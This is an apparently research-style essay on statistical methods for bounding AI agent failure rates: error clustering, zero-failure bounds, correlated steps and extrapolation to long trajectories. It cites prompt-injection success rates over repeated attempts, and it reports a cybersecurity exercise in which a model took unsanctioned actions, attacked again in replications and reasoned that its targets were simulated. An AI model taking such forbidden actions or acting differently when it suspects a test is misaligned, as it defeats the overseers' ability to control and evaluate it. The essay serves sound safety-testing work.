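The Institute's account contains evidence both for a mixture and for errors that lead to errors. In some trajectories, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to wrongly believe that it couldn't solve the task within the limits, which raised the risk from the first step. But in other trajectories the agent acted this way even though its instructions were sufficient. Some agents also found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online, so the trajectories weren't fully independent. Neither a mixture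 of independent trajectories nor a model of steps within one trajectory allows for this dependence.

### Repeated attacks on the same model

Results from prompt injection tests can also be compared with the formula. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. Testers report how often an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts, so an attempt takes the place of a step. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) covers two later models.

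| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Observed | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The formula gives too high a value in every row. The gap is small when the expected number of successes is well below one, as in the last two rows, and large after 100 or 200 attempts. For Opus 4.6, the formula gives 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

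A two-type mixture fits the Opus 4.5 results closely. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases, and attacks never succeed in the other 37%, the predicted success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%. The model has two adjustable parameters and matches three observations, so only one observation tests the fit. A beta distribution matched to the first two observations predicts about 85% after 100 attempts, which is far too high.

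The fit doesn't show that 37% of cases are immune, because a case where an attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would look the same after 100. The mixture also doesn't explain why cases differ, which might depend on what the attacker wants the model to do, the attacker's skill or the setting.

### When errors cause errors

Errors also cluster when one error makes the next more likely, as with the persistent agent described earlier. Suppose such an agent has no trajectory types and errs after 0.3% of clean steps and 70% of erroneous ones. Its long-run error rate is 1%. If its first step also has a 1% risk of error, about 15% of its 50-step trajectories fail, close to the 17% for the beta mixture.

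The cause matters because the remedies differ. An agent that misreads a tenth of its tasks should ask a question before it starts, since restoring it to an earlier step doesn't help if it had already misread the task by then. A question at the start wouldn't help the persistent agent, but restarting it after each error would help a great deal. The two also differ on longer tasks, because the persistent agent's hazard stays at 0.3% however long it has worked without an error, so its failure rate climbs towards 100%.

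You can't always tell the two explanations apart from a record of which steps went wrong. Imagine an agent that becomes more error-prone with every error and more reliable with every clean step. After i steps, k of which went wrong, its chance of an error at the next step is (0.1 + k)/(10 + i), so it starts at 1%, like the beta mixture. The chance of an error followed by a clean step is 1% × 90%, or 0.9%, and the chance of a clean step followed by an error is 99% × 0.91%, also 0.9%. The beta mixture gives the same 0.9% for both sequences.

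The match holds for every sequence of every length. This process is called Pólya's urn. Every error affects later steps in the urn and none does in the mixture, yet no number of logs from complete trajectories could tell them apart. Real agents are unlikely to follow the urn's rule exactly, but a tester who wants to identify the cause still has to run experiments or make a further assumption, such as that an error's effect fades.

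### Counting errors per trajectory

The simplest check is to count the errors in each trajectory and compare the spread of these counts with the binomial distribution, which applies when steps are independent and have equal risk. The table gives the expected counts in 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps for four agents that make errors on 1% of their steps.

| Agent | No errors | One | Two or three | Four or more |
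|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps (binomial) | 605 | 306 | 88 | 2 |
| Two types | 901 | 3 | 22 | 75 |
| Beta mixture | 832 | 71 | 52 | 45 |
| Persistent agent | 853 | 43 | 52 | 52 |

The binomial row is easy to rule out. Among 100 trajectories of the beta mixture or the persistent agent, about five would contain four or more errors, compared with about one in 600 if steps were independent. The two-type agent is also easy to recognise, because hardly any of its trajectories contain exactly one error.

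The beta mixture and the persistent agent are much harder to tell apart, because their count distributions differ by only a few percentage points in each column. The variance of the count is 0.5 for independent steps, 2.7 for both mixtures and 2.6 for the persistent agent. So this comparison can show that errors cluster, but it can seldom show what causes the clustering.

Comparing the variation in error counts with a binomial can mislead in both directions. If trajectories differ in length, their error counts vary more than the binomial predicts, even when every step carries the same risk. If every trajectory has the same few risky steps, such as one payment and one database migration, the counts vary slightly less than the binomial predicts, which can hide some clustering.

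### Error rates before and after an error

The order of the errors gives information that the counts don't. In both mixtures, a trajectory with an error at one step has a 10% chance of an error at each other step. For the persistent agent, the chance is 70% at the next step, 17% after five steps, 4% after ten and back to 1% after twenty. A tester can plot the error rate against the distance from an earlier error to see whether it falls.

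Fading is evidence against a pure mixture, but a lack of fading isn't evidence for one, because an agent's first error might do permanent damage. Suppose the chance of an error is 0.2% per step until the first error and 10% per step afterwards. The order of errors then distinguishes this case from a mixture. Among trajectories with an error at step 25, 10% also have one at step 45, but only about 4% have one at step 5. In a mixture both figures would be 10%, because a trajectory's type is the same before and after any error.

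However, comparing the steps before an error with the steps after it doesn't expose the persistent agent, because in the long run its error rate is 70% both just before and just after an error. A tester therefore needs both comparisons, one to detect damage that fades and the other to detect damage that lasts.

The memory test in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the same kind of information. In the two-type case, the chance of an error is 10% after an error followed by a clean step, but 0.8% after two clean steps. A model based on the last two steps therefore predicts better than one based on the last step alone, and with enough data the test rejects the first-order chain. The earlier step only gives evidence of the trajectory's type, but a tester might wrongly conclude that the agent's errors affect its later steps. The persistent agent, whose errors do cause further errors, passes the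 test because its next step depends only on the present one.

A difficult stretch of work can also look like fading. If steps 20 to 30 involve an awkward spreadsheet, errors will cluster there and nowhere else, even if none of them causes another. Such a stretch could explain Lee's result on off-path tool calls.

Comparing attempts at the same task by the same model further helps separate errors caused by the task from errors that spread. If the task causes the errors at steps 20 to 30, other attempts will go wrong there too, but an error that spreads will affect only its own attempt. Suppose that when one attempt has an error at step 20, step 21 goes wrong 30% of the time in that attempt and 25% of the time in other attempts at the task. Then most of the apparent effect of the error at step 20 comes from the task.

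This method has trouble with agents whose attempts follow different routes, because step 21 in one attempt may have no counterpart in another. It also can't recognise a type that varies between attempts. If an agent misreads an ambiguous request once in ten attempts, the other nine look normal, and the errors in the tenth seem to have spread from an early step. That interpretation is partly right, because the misreading is an error at step 1 that causes later ones. Whether the attempts look like a mixture or like errors causing errors depends partly on whether the tester starts counting before or after the misreading.

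### Continuing from a saved state

When logs are not enough to tell whether an error makes later errors more likely, an experiment can settle the question. The tester saves the agent's complete state at some step, including its context, files and any simulated services, and runs many copies from there. By chance, some copies make an error at the next step and others don't. Since the copies were identical until then, any later difference between the two groups must come from that error or what it changed.

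In a mixture, copies that make an error on the first step do as well afterwards as copies that don't. If the saved state comes from a misread trajectory in the two-type case, 88% of copies in both groups make at least one error in the following 20 steps. For the persistent agent, the figure is 72% for copies that have just made an error and 6% for those that haven't. Ten copies in each group would usually be enough to see that difference. The same experiment separates the beta mixture from Pólya's urn, which is impossible from logs alone.

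Errors may be too rare to provide enough copies for the first group. At an error rate of 1%, a tester would need about 1,000 copies to get ten that go wrong. The tester can plant an error instead, as Sinha and colleagues did with wrong totals, though a planted error may be easier or harder to notice than a natural one. For rare forbidden actions, the main difficulty is running enough continuations. A tester needs roughly 23,000 copies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that an error doubles the risk of such an action from 0.1% to 0.2% per continuation.

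The result also depends on which state the tester saves. If an agent misreads a date at step 3 and the tester saves the state at step 10, every copy inherits the wrong date. The groups do equally badly, and the trajectory seems to have been at risk from the start. Saving the state at several points, including before the first step, shows when the risk appeared. If copies that start before the first step fail only 10% of the time, and copies that start at step 10 nearly always fail, something that happened in between made the trajectory likely to fail.

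*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* used a similar design to find the step at which the agent's success rate drops most. The success rate at the first saved state is more useful than the position of the drop when testing for a mixture. A low rate at that state suggests that the problem lies in the task or the instructions.

Some conditions can't be saved. A flaky website may work again by the time the copies start, which would remove the shared condition that made the original trajectory risky. For the same reason, testers usually have to replace real people and services with simulated ones. After the incident at UK AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked again in simulated replications of the exercise, with similar results in other models. This suggests that much of the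 risk came from the conditions of the exercise, and that the original actions were more than a rare slip that led to others. But the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in the original incident, and in the replications they were.

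## What does a test without failures show when steps are correlated?

If trajectories are independent, a test without failures puts the same upper limit on the trajectory failure rate however strongly the steps within each trajectory are correlated. Correlation between steps does weaken the limit on the average failure rate per step, and dependence between trajectories weakens both limits. In this section, a failure is a forbidden event, such as an agent sending a customer's data to a stranger, and the agent may continue and fail again in the same trajectory.

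### The zero-failure bound

If N independent trials each fail with probability p, the chance that none of them fails is (1−p)^N. For 200 trials, that chance is 13% if p is 1%, but only 1.8% if p is 2%. A clean test of this size is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 2% and weak evidence against 1%. By convention, testers report the rate at which the chance of a clean test is exactly 5%:

(1−p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

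This is the 95% zero-failure bound. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1−p) is about −p when p is small, the bound is close to 3/N. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Exact bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.50% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% |

For 99% confidence, 4.6 takes the place of 3.

An agent whose failure rate is above the 95% confidence bound would complete such a test without failing less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the tested agent's rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

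The bound also assumes that the developer ran one test and reported it. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 1.49%, and after every test with a failure the developer makes a change that has no effect and starts a new test of 200 trials. Each test has a 5% chance of having no failures, so the developer has about an even chance of getting a test without failures within 14 tests.

### One test, counted two ways

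Suppose a tester runs an agent through 200 trajectories of 50 steps each and sees no failures. The tester can count this as 10,000 steps or as 200 trajectories.

Observing 10,000 steps without a failure gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate per step. If steps are independent, this implies a bound of 1.49% per 50-step trajectory. Observing 200 trajectories without a failure gives the same 1.49% bound directly.

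The agreement is exact for any number m of trajectories of n steps. The calculation from the step count sets (1−p)^(mn) equal to 0.05. Taking the m-th root of both sides gives (1−p)^n = 0.05^(1/m). The left side is the formula's chance of a clean trajectory, and the right side is the same chance calculated from the trajectory count.

Counting trajectories requires no assumption about steps, so the result holds for any pattern of dependence within a trajectory. If the steps are strongly correlated, a tester who counts steps claims too low an average rate per step, but the formula then overestimates how fast that rate adds up over 50 steps, and the two errors cancel. A safety case can therefore ignore correlation between steps if it concerns only the chance of a forbidden event in a 50-step trajectory. Claims about longer trajectories need separate treatment, which the next section covers.

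The match is exact only if all trajectories have the same length. Suppose 100 of the trajectories had 10 steps and 100 had 90. The two counts would still give nearly the same upper bound on the average failure rate per trajectory, 1.48% and 1.49%. But for the short tasks alone, the step count gives a bound of 0.3% per trajectory, while the 100 trajectories without failures give 2.95%. The 0.3% bound relies mostly on steps from the long tasks, which may be quite different work.

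### The average rate per step

The three agents below would each have a 5% chance of passing the 200-by-50 test.

| How the agent fails | Trajectories with a failure | Failures in each of those | Average failure rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, independent failures | 1.49% | almost always 1 | 0.03% |
| Bursts of ten | 1.49% | 10 | 0.30% |
| Every step of a bad trajectory | 1.49% | 50 | 1.49% |

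This average is the pooled step rate, or failures per step. It equals the trajectory failure rate times the average number of failures in a failing trajectory, divided by the 50 steps. The test limits the trajectory failure rate to 1.49%, but it can't limit the number of failures in a failing trajectory, because no trajectory failed. The bound on the average rate is therefore 0.03% if each failing trajectory has one failed step, and rises to 1.49% if all 50 steps fail.

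This difference matters for claims about the amount of harm. In a deployment of 100,000 trajectories of this length, a test without failures is consistent with up to about 1,490 trajectories with a failure, whatever the correlation. Those trajectories could contain about 1,500 failures in total or about 74,000, depending on how strongly the steps are correlated. If each failure is a wrong refund, 74,000 failures would cost about 50 times as much as 1,500.

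Data on other agents could suggest how many failures to expect in a failing trajectory. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity exercise, 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in ten trajectories, an average of 1.9 each. With that degree of clustering, the bound on the average rate would be about 0.06%. But a different kind of forbidden action by a different agent might cluster much more.

The 0.03% bound holds under any correlation between steps if it is read as a bound on the average *hazard* over the 50 step positions. The hazard of a step is the chance that it fails given that no earlier step has. By the chain rule, the chance of a clean trajectory is the product of one minus the hazard at each step. The geometric mean of these 50 factors is at least 0.05^(1/10,000), and their arithmetic mean is at least as large, so the average hazard is at most 0.03%. The bound for any single position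 is much weaker. If the agent always makes its one payment at step 50, the test contains only 200 payments, and the bound on the risk of that step is 1.49%.

### Klotz's model of dependent trials

The persistent agent in the previous section, whose errors came in streaks, followed a simple model by Klotz (1973), in *Statistical Inference in Bernoulli Trials with Dependence*, who applied it to rainfall. Its parameters are the average failure rate x and the chance λ that a step fails if the step before it failed. To keep the average rate at x on every step, the chance of a failure after a clean step has to be

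(1−λ)x / (1−x)

If λ equals x, a failure doesn't change the chance that the next step fails, so the steps are independent. If λ is 0.9, a streak of failures lasts ten steps on average, and new streaks start about one-tenth as often as steps fail.

A trajectory of n steps is clean if the first step is clean and no later step starts a streak, which has the probability

(1−x) × (1 − (1−λ)x/(1−x))^(n−1)

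For a test of 200 trajectories with 50 steps each, the tester raises the probability that a trajectory has no failures to the 200th power, sets the result equal to 0.05 and solves for x, the average failure rate per step. With λ = 0.9, the upper bound on x is 0.25%, more than eight times the 0.03% bound for independent steps.

A rough count gives the same answer. The first step of each trajectory fails with probability x, so it counts as one observation of x. Each of the other 49 steps follows a clean step and has only about a tenth of that risk, so it counts as a tenth of an observation. Each trajectory then counts as 1 + 4.9 = 5.9 observations, and the test's effective sample size is 1,180 instead of 10,000. Dividing 3 by 1,180 gives 0.25%.

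The table also gives the bound for a single trajectory of 10,000 steps, which has the same number of steps but only one fresh start.

| Chance λ that a failure follows a failure | 200 trajectories of 50 steps | One trajectory of 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Same as after a clean step | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 0.9 | 0.25% | 0.30% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 1.49% | 95% |

If every step repeats the outcome of the first, a trajectory counts as one observation regardless of its length, and one observation without a failure rules out only very high failure rates. Starting each trajectory fresh limits this problem, because a run of repeated outcomes can't continue from one trajectory into the next.

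Klotz also gives a test of independence based on the number of runs (unbroken stretches of failures or of successes). The test can't detect dependence when no step fails, because every trajectory then consists of one run.

### The design effect is only a guide

Survey statisticians use a shortcut for correlated observations. If p is the average failure rate and ρ is the average correlation between two steps of the same trajectory, the variance of the number of failures in n steps is

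n × p(1−p) × (1 + (n−1)ρ)

If steps were independent, the variance of the number of failures in n steps would be n × p(1−p). Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (n−1)ρ, called the design effect. Dividing the number of steps by the design effect gives an effective sample size.

The mixtures in the previous section had a correlation of 1/11, or 0.09. With 50 steps per trajectory, the design effect is 5.5. The 10,000 steps therefore give about as much information as 1,830 independent steps, and the bound on the average rate is 0.16%. The table compares this bound with the exact bound for three agents whose steps all have this correlation.

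| Agent | Failures in each failing trajectory | Exact bound on the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly independent failures, plus a few trajectories that fail at every step | 1.1 | 0.03% |
| Beta mixture | 2.7 | 0.08% |
| Two types, one of which never fails | 4.6 | 0.14% |
| Design effect | | 0.16% |

The shortcut is too cautious in every row, by a factor of up to five. When failures are rare, the design effect is almost equal to the number of failures in a trajectory, averaged over *failures*. For example, if one trajectory has one failure and another has nine, the plain average is five, but the average over failures is 8.2 because nine of the ten failures are in the second trajectory. The bound depends on the plain average, which is never larger than the average over failures. A tester who knows the correlation can therefore use the design effect as a limit close to the worst case.

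ρ has to be the average correlation over all pairs of steps. In Klotz's model with λ = 0.9, the correlation is about 0.9 between neighbouring steps but only 0.12 between steps 20 apart, and the average over the 50 steps is about 0.29. This average gives a bound of 0.46%, nearly twice the exact 0.25%. Using the correlation between neighbours instead gives 1.3%.

A bigger difficulty is that a test with no failures cannot be used to estimate ρ. Every trajectory has zero failures, so the observed variance is zero, and so is the variance expected from independent steps at the observed failure rate. If the true average rate is low enough, a clean record is almost certain whatever the correlation. The tester has to estimate ρ from other data, such as how ordinary errors cluster within the same trajectories. Applying that estimate to forbidden actions is a guess, because an agent that often repeats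 a mistyped command may never repeat a leak of customer data, or may repeat it fifty times in a row.

### Testing whole missions

Engineers who test control software have dealt with correlated failures for decades. Bishop's *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* gives experimental and theoretical evidence that the inputs that trigger a bug are often clustered in one region. A control program reads a temperature or a position many times a second, and each reading is close to the last. Once the readings enter the region, the program fails repeatedly, and once they leave, it may work for a long time. If the readings wander at random, the chance of a failure falls as the time since the last failure grows. Even a bug triggered by many inputs can therefore stay hidden through a long test that starts far from those inputs.

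*On Testing Process Control Software for Reliability Assessment* (Strigini, 1996) studies correlation between successive failures in such software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports two causes from that work. A first failure may corrupt the program's internal state, which makes the next failures more likely, or the program's surroundings may become steadily more demanding. In agents, a wrong value in the context closely resembles the corrupted state, and a website that fails all afternoon closely resembles the demanding surroundings.

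In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for suppliers to the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) recommend that if successive operations are strongly correlated, each test run should be a whole mission and the requirement should specify the probability of surviving one. For an agent, that means counting trajectories. If whole missions are too long to test, they suggest dividing them into phases that the tester can sample independently. Another option is to create "renewal points", after which the software behaves as if it had just started. A reset can do this if the inputs after it don't depend on those before it. If a harness cleared only an agent's context, earlier mistakes would remain in files and accounts and could still affect later steps.

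They also warn against a few very long tests when some missions are riskier than others for unknown reasons. Suppose one mission in ten is risky. Five missions of 2,000 steps contain as many steps as the 200-by-50 test, but there is a 59% chance that none of the five is risky, in which case the tester would learn nothing about the risky missions. With 200 randomly chosen missions, the chance of including no risky ones is below one in a billion.

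### Bayesian assessment without independence

The bounds so far assume the tester knows that the trials are independent or knows how they depend on one another. Bayesian methods let the tester be unsure about the dependence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use Klotz's model and treat both x and λ as unknown. A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how confident to be that x is below some target.

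Bayesian inference normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives the probability the tester assigned to every combination of x and λ before the test. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about the prior, and uses the prior consistent with them that leaves the least confidence in the target. Salako and Zhao's theorem requires a full prior for the average rate x, the probability that successive outcomes are positively correlated, and the probability that they are negatively correlated. The tester's prior confidence in the target must also lie within limits set by those two probabilities. The theorem then gives the lowest confidence that any such prior allows after n trials without failures.

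In their examples, the tester assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation. Confidence that the target is met at first grows almost as fast as it would under independence, then peaks and sinks towards zero, even though no trial has failed. They prove that this happens whenever the probability of positive correlation is above zero. Allowing for negative correlation makes no visible difference.

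Their second paper, which reports Strigini's work, reaches a similar result from weaker beliefs. The tester needs only a probability that the software meets a goal stricter than the target, along with the two doubts about correlation, rather than a full prior for x. In one example, the tester is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below one in 10,000.

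A simplified version of that example shows the mechanism. The trials here are trajectories. Before the test, the tester believes one of three things about the agent:

- **Good (75%):** it fails once in 100,000 trajectories, independently.
- **Bad (20%):** it fails just over once in 10,000 trajectories, independently.
- **Bad and correlated (5%):** its average rate is the same as for the bad agent, but all trajectories in a test share one fate, so a test contains either no failures or nothing else.

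The last column shows what happens if the tester moves the 5% to the second belief, and so has no doubt about independence.

| Clean trajectories | Confidence that the agent is good | The same without the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 88% |
| 40,000 | 90% | 99.1% |
| 100,000 | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 300,000 | 43% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | over 99.9% |

The first 40,000 trajectories without a failure are mostly evidence against the ordinary bad agent, which would probably have failed by then. After 300,000, even the good agent should have failed about three times, so the clean record is better explained by a test in which failures can't show up one at a time. For example, Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may be easier than real use, or that the check that decides whether a trial failed may be faulty.

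The decline doesn't require perfect correlation, because a clean record is evidence only about how often an agent starts to fail. In Klotz's model, an agent with an average failure rate of one in 10,000 and λ = 0.99 begins a streak of failures about once in a million trials. It would therefore be more likely than the good agent to complete 300,000 trials without a failure.

This counterintuitive decline follows from the tester's initial beliefs that even the good agent sometimes fails and that the test may be uninformative. If the tester instead thinks the failure rate may be exactly zero, clean trials never lower confidence in the agent. If the tester assigns a 70% probability to a zero failure rate and 5% to positive correlation, the lowest possible confidence rises towards 93% with clean testing but cannot exceed it. To get past 95%, the tester would first have to reduce the probability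 of positive correlation to below 3.7%. Salako and Zhao consider a zero rate plausible for simple protection systems in nuclear plants, but not for self-driving software, which relies on machine learning. For an AI agent, it seems plausible mainly where the harness makes the forbidden action impossible, for instance by denying permission to delete files.

Isolated failures can also restore confidence, because they show that the test can detect a failure and that failures don't all come together. In Salako and Zhao's self-driving example, confidence that the car meets its target eventually approaches certainty if the record has a few isolated failures, but not if it has none. But with each failure, the tester needs far more trials to reach the same confidence.

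A tester who has seen no failures can check the grader directly. *APIFlow-Bench* used a grader only after the grader had failed an agent that did nothing, passed the reference solution, and failed that solution when the evidence for each check was corrupted. A reviewer who then tried to fool the finished grader still found six flaws, which were all fixed. To check whether a grader catches forbidden actions, a tester can plant some in recorded trajectories and see whether the grader flags them. If it does, the tester has good grounds for lowering the 5%, though a working grader doesn't show that the tasks are as hard as real ones.

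### When trajectories depend on one another

The 1.49% bound requires the 200 trajectories to be independent. That is more plausible than independence between steps, because each trajectory starts afresh, but trajectories often share a task, a model or a test environment.

*APIFlow-Bench* shows how much the choice of unit can matter, though its example has no successes rather than no failures. In 18 of its 226 chains of subtasks, none of the 19 models passed in any of five attempts. A tester can use these results to estimate an upper limit on the pass rate for such a chain.

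| What counts as independent | Number | 95% bound | What the bound limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 95 | 3.1% | Pass rate per attempt |
| Models | 19 | 14.6% | Chance that a model passes at least once in five attempts |
| Separate lines of model development | about 7 | 34.8% | The same chance |

The first two rows repeat the 200-by-50 test on a small scale, with five attempts by one model in place of the 50 steps. If a model's attempts are independent, a pass rate of 3.1% gives a 14.6% chance of at least one pass in five. If a model either always passes or never does, the pass rate per attempt could be as high as 14.6%.

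The third row differs because it concerns dependence between the units themselves. The 19 models come from roughly seven independent training pipelines, and models from the same developer probably share much of their data and methods. If two such models always fail the same tasks, the second adds no evidence. Treating the seven pipelines as the units raises the bound from 14.6% to 34.8%, and this time no conversion makes the two counts agree.

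Even the seven may not be independent. On these 18 chains, the grader checks intermediate steps that the instructions don't mention. A reference solution passes, so the tasks are solvable, but Postman leaves open whether the models failed because of the omission or because of their ability. If the omission caused the failures, all the models failed for the same reason. The chains also aren't 18 separate findings, since 17 of them belong to two of the simulated worlds.

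A safety test can have the same weakness. Suppose the 200 clean trajectories were five attempts at each of 40 tasks, and the tasks came from eight simulated companies. If the agent's behaviour depends only on the task, so that all five attempts at it fail or none do, the tester has 40 independent observations and a bound of 7.2%. If it depends only on the company, the tester has eight, and the bound is 31%. The correct bound is probably somewhere between 1.49% and 31%, but the clean record can't show where, or how steps cluster.

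Testers can avoid this problem by running the 200 trajectories on 200 different tasks, drawn at random from the work the agent will do. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1.49%, even if the task fully determines whether the agent fails. Five attempts at each of 40 tasks are better for measuring consistency, but new tasks are more informative than repeated ones for bounding the failure rate in deployment. Reusing one environment can cause the same problem. If all 200 tasks run in one simulated company whose files contain nothing worth leaking, they may still provide only one independent observation.

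## Can tests on short trajectories support claims about longer ones?

Tests on short trajectories can support claims about longer ones only with an added assumption about what happens after the last tested step. In this section, a failure is a forbidden event, and a trajectory fails if it contains at least one. If two agents each fail in 10% of 50-step trajectories, one may still fail in 10% of 500-step trajectories and the other in 65%. If the hazard rises after step 50, the short tests set no upper limit on the failure rate for longer trajectories.

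### From 50 steps to 500

For the two-type agent described earlier, only the 10% of trajectories in which the agent misreads the task can fail. About 10% of all its trajectories have failed by step 50, and still only 10% by step 500. An agent with a constant hazard of 0.21% per step also fails in 10% of 50-step trajectories. But the probability that it avoids failure in all ten 50-step stretches of a 500-step trajectory is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so 65% of those trajectories fail.

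The table adds three other agents with nearly the same record at 50 steps.

| How the hazard behaves | Failed by step 50 | First failures in steps 41–50, per 1,000 trajectories | Failed by step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, one of which never fails | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Two types, the better of which fails once in 5,000 steps | 11% | 3 | 19% |
| Falls steadily (Weibull, κ = 0.6) | 10% | 12 | 34% |
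| Constant | 10% | 19 | 65% |
| Constant to step 50, then five times as high | 10% | 19 | 99% |

A tester with 1,000 short trajectories can tell some of these agents apart by recording when each first failure occurs. The constant hazard produces 19 first failures in the last ten steps, while the first mixture produces one. The two mixtures are much harder to tell apart. The second produces three late failures, and a difference between one and three could easily be chance, even though the mixtures' failure rates at 500 steps differ by a factor of nearly two. The last two agents behave identically up to step 50, so no number of 50-step trajectories can distinguish them.

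Without an assumption about later steps, a test on short trajectories gives only a lower limit on the failure rate of longer ones. If 10% of trajectories fail by step 50, at least 10% fail by step 500, because the early failures still count.

A late rise in the hazard is quite plausible for AI agents. Suppose a harness summarizes the history when the context fills up, around step 120, and the summary leaves out an instruction never to email customers. A 50-step test would end before this happened. Sinha and colleagues saw a related effect in the Gemma 3 models, whose accuracy collapsed as their context filled up. Long tasks may also contain work that short ones lack, such as a payment at the end.

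### Two ways to spend 10,000 steps

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test steps and sees no failures. With 200 trajectories of 50 steps, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of a 50-step trajectory is 1.49%. If the hazard stays constant, the bound for a 500-step trajectory is 1 − 0.9851¹⁰, or 13.9%. With 20 trajectories of 500 steps, the bound for a 500-step trajectory is also 13.9%, without any assumption about the hazard.

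| | 200 trajectories of 50 steps | 20 trajectories of 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for the first 50 steps | 1.49% | 13.9% |
| Bound for 500 steps | 13.9% if the hazard doesn't rise, otherwise none | 13.9% |
| Chance of including no task of a risky kind that makes up 2% of tasks | 1.8% | 67% |

The short trajectories give a valid bound for 500 steps if the hazard is constant or falling, though the bound is cautious if the hazard is falling. The long trajectories' bound for the first 50 steps is still 13.9%, because all the risk could lie in those steps, as it nearly does in the two-type mixture. It drops to 1.49% only if the early hazard is no higher than the later one. Long trajectories also cover fewer tasks, so they are more likely to miss a risky kind of task, as Strigini and Littlewood warned.

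Splitting the budget between 100 short trajectories and ten long ones raises the assumption-free bound for 500 steps to 26%, because only the ten long trajectories cover steps 51 to 500.

### What a 1% claim costs

To claim a failure rate below 1% at 500 steps with 95% confidence, a developer needs 299 independent trajectories of that length without a failure, or 149,500 steps. Assuming a constant hazard would reduce the elapsed time but not the total number of steps. The developer would need 2,981 independent trajectories of 50 steps without a failure, which is also about 149,000 steps.

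For software agents, that saving may be small. The agent in the Alex Turner trajectory took 98 actions in 22 minutes, and at that pace 500 steps take about two hours. The 299 trajectories would take 23 days one after another, but about two hours if the developer can run 299 copies of the test environment at once. Copying the environment doesn't shorten work that has to wait for real people or real deadlines.

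The agent's failure rate also has to be well below the claimed limit for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails in 0.5% of these trajectories has only a 22% chance of completing 299 of them without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A developer who decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs 473 trajectories instead of 299.

### Testing the late steps directly

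The most direct way to check for a rising hazard is to measure the hazard at late steps, which doesn't require starting every trajectory at step 1. Suppose a tester saves the agent's state at step 450 in 20 long trajectories and runs ten copies from each saved state through the last 50 steps. This produces 200 continuations and takes 10,000 additional steps.

If none fails, the bound for those steps is between 1.49% and 13.9%. It is 1.49% if failures depend only on chance events after step 450, and 13.9% if they depend on something in the saved history, such as a misread instruction, because there are only 20 histories.

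A tester could get 200 different histories with fewer resources by writing them, as Sinha and colleagues did, but making them realistic is difficult. The files and accounts have to match the transcript, and a tidy artificial history would contain fewer uncorrected errors than a real one has by step 450. Those errors may be why the late hazard is high. Before relying on such tests, the tester should check that the agent makes ordinary errors about as often after an artificial history as after a real one.

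### Restarting from a checked state

A developer can also build a long trajectory out of short ones. Suppose the harness ends a session every 50 steps, checks the files, the accounts and the note for the next session, and starts a new one with an empty context. If the check works, each session begins much as the first did, so each restart is one of the renewal points that Strigini and Littlewood suggest. MAKER is an extreme case because it started afresh at every move.

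If the developer tests 200 sessions drawn at random from all ten positions in the task and none fails, the average failure rate per session is at most 1.49%, with 95% confidence. The chance of any failure in ten sessions is at most the sum of their failure rates, or 14.9%. This is slightly higher than the 13.9% bound for independent sessions with equal failure rates, but it holds even if a failure in one session makes failures in others more likely.

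Adding bounds gives a looser result than necessary if the developer has tested each position separately. With 200 clean sessions at each of the ten positions, each position has a bound of 1.49%, and the sum is again 14.9%, despite ten times as much testing. Considering all the results together gives a much tighter bound. By the chain rule, the chance that all 2,000 sessions are clean equals the 200th power of the chance that a ten-session task is clean. The calculation is the same as for 200 complete tasks, so the bound for the whole task is 1.49%.

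Both calculations assume that every session starts from a correct state. Suppose 5% of sessions leave something wrong behind and the check misses a tenth of those cases. Then 0.5% of handovers pass on a wrong state, and the nine handovers add up to 4.5 percentage points, which raises 14.9% to 19.4%. The developer can test the check by planting errors like those that sessions leave behind. If the check catches all 29 of 29 planted errors, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of such errors.

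### Extrapolating with a fitted chain

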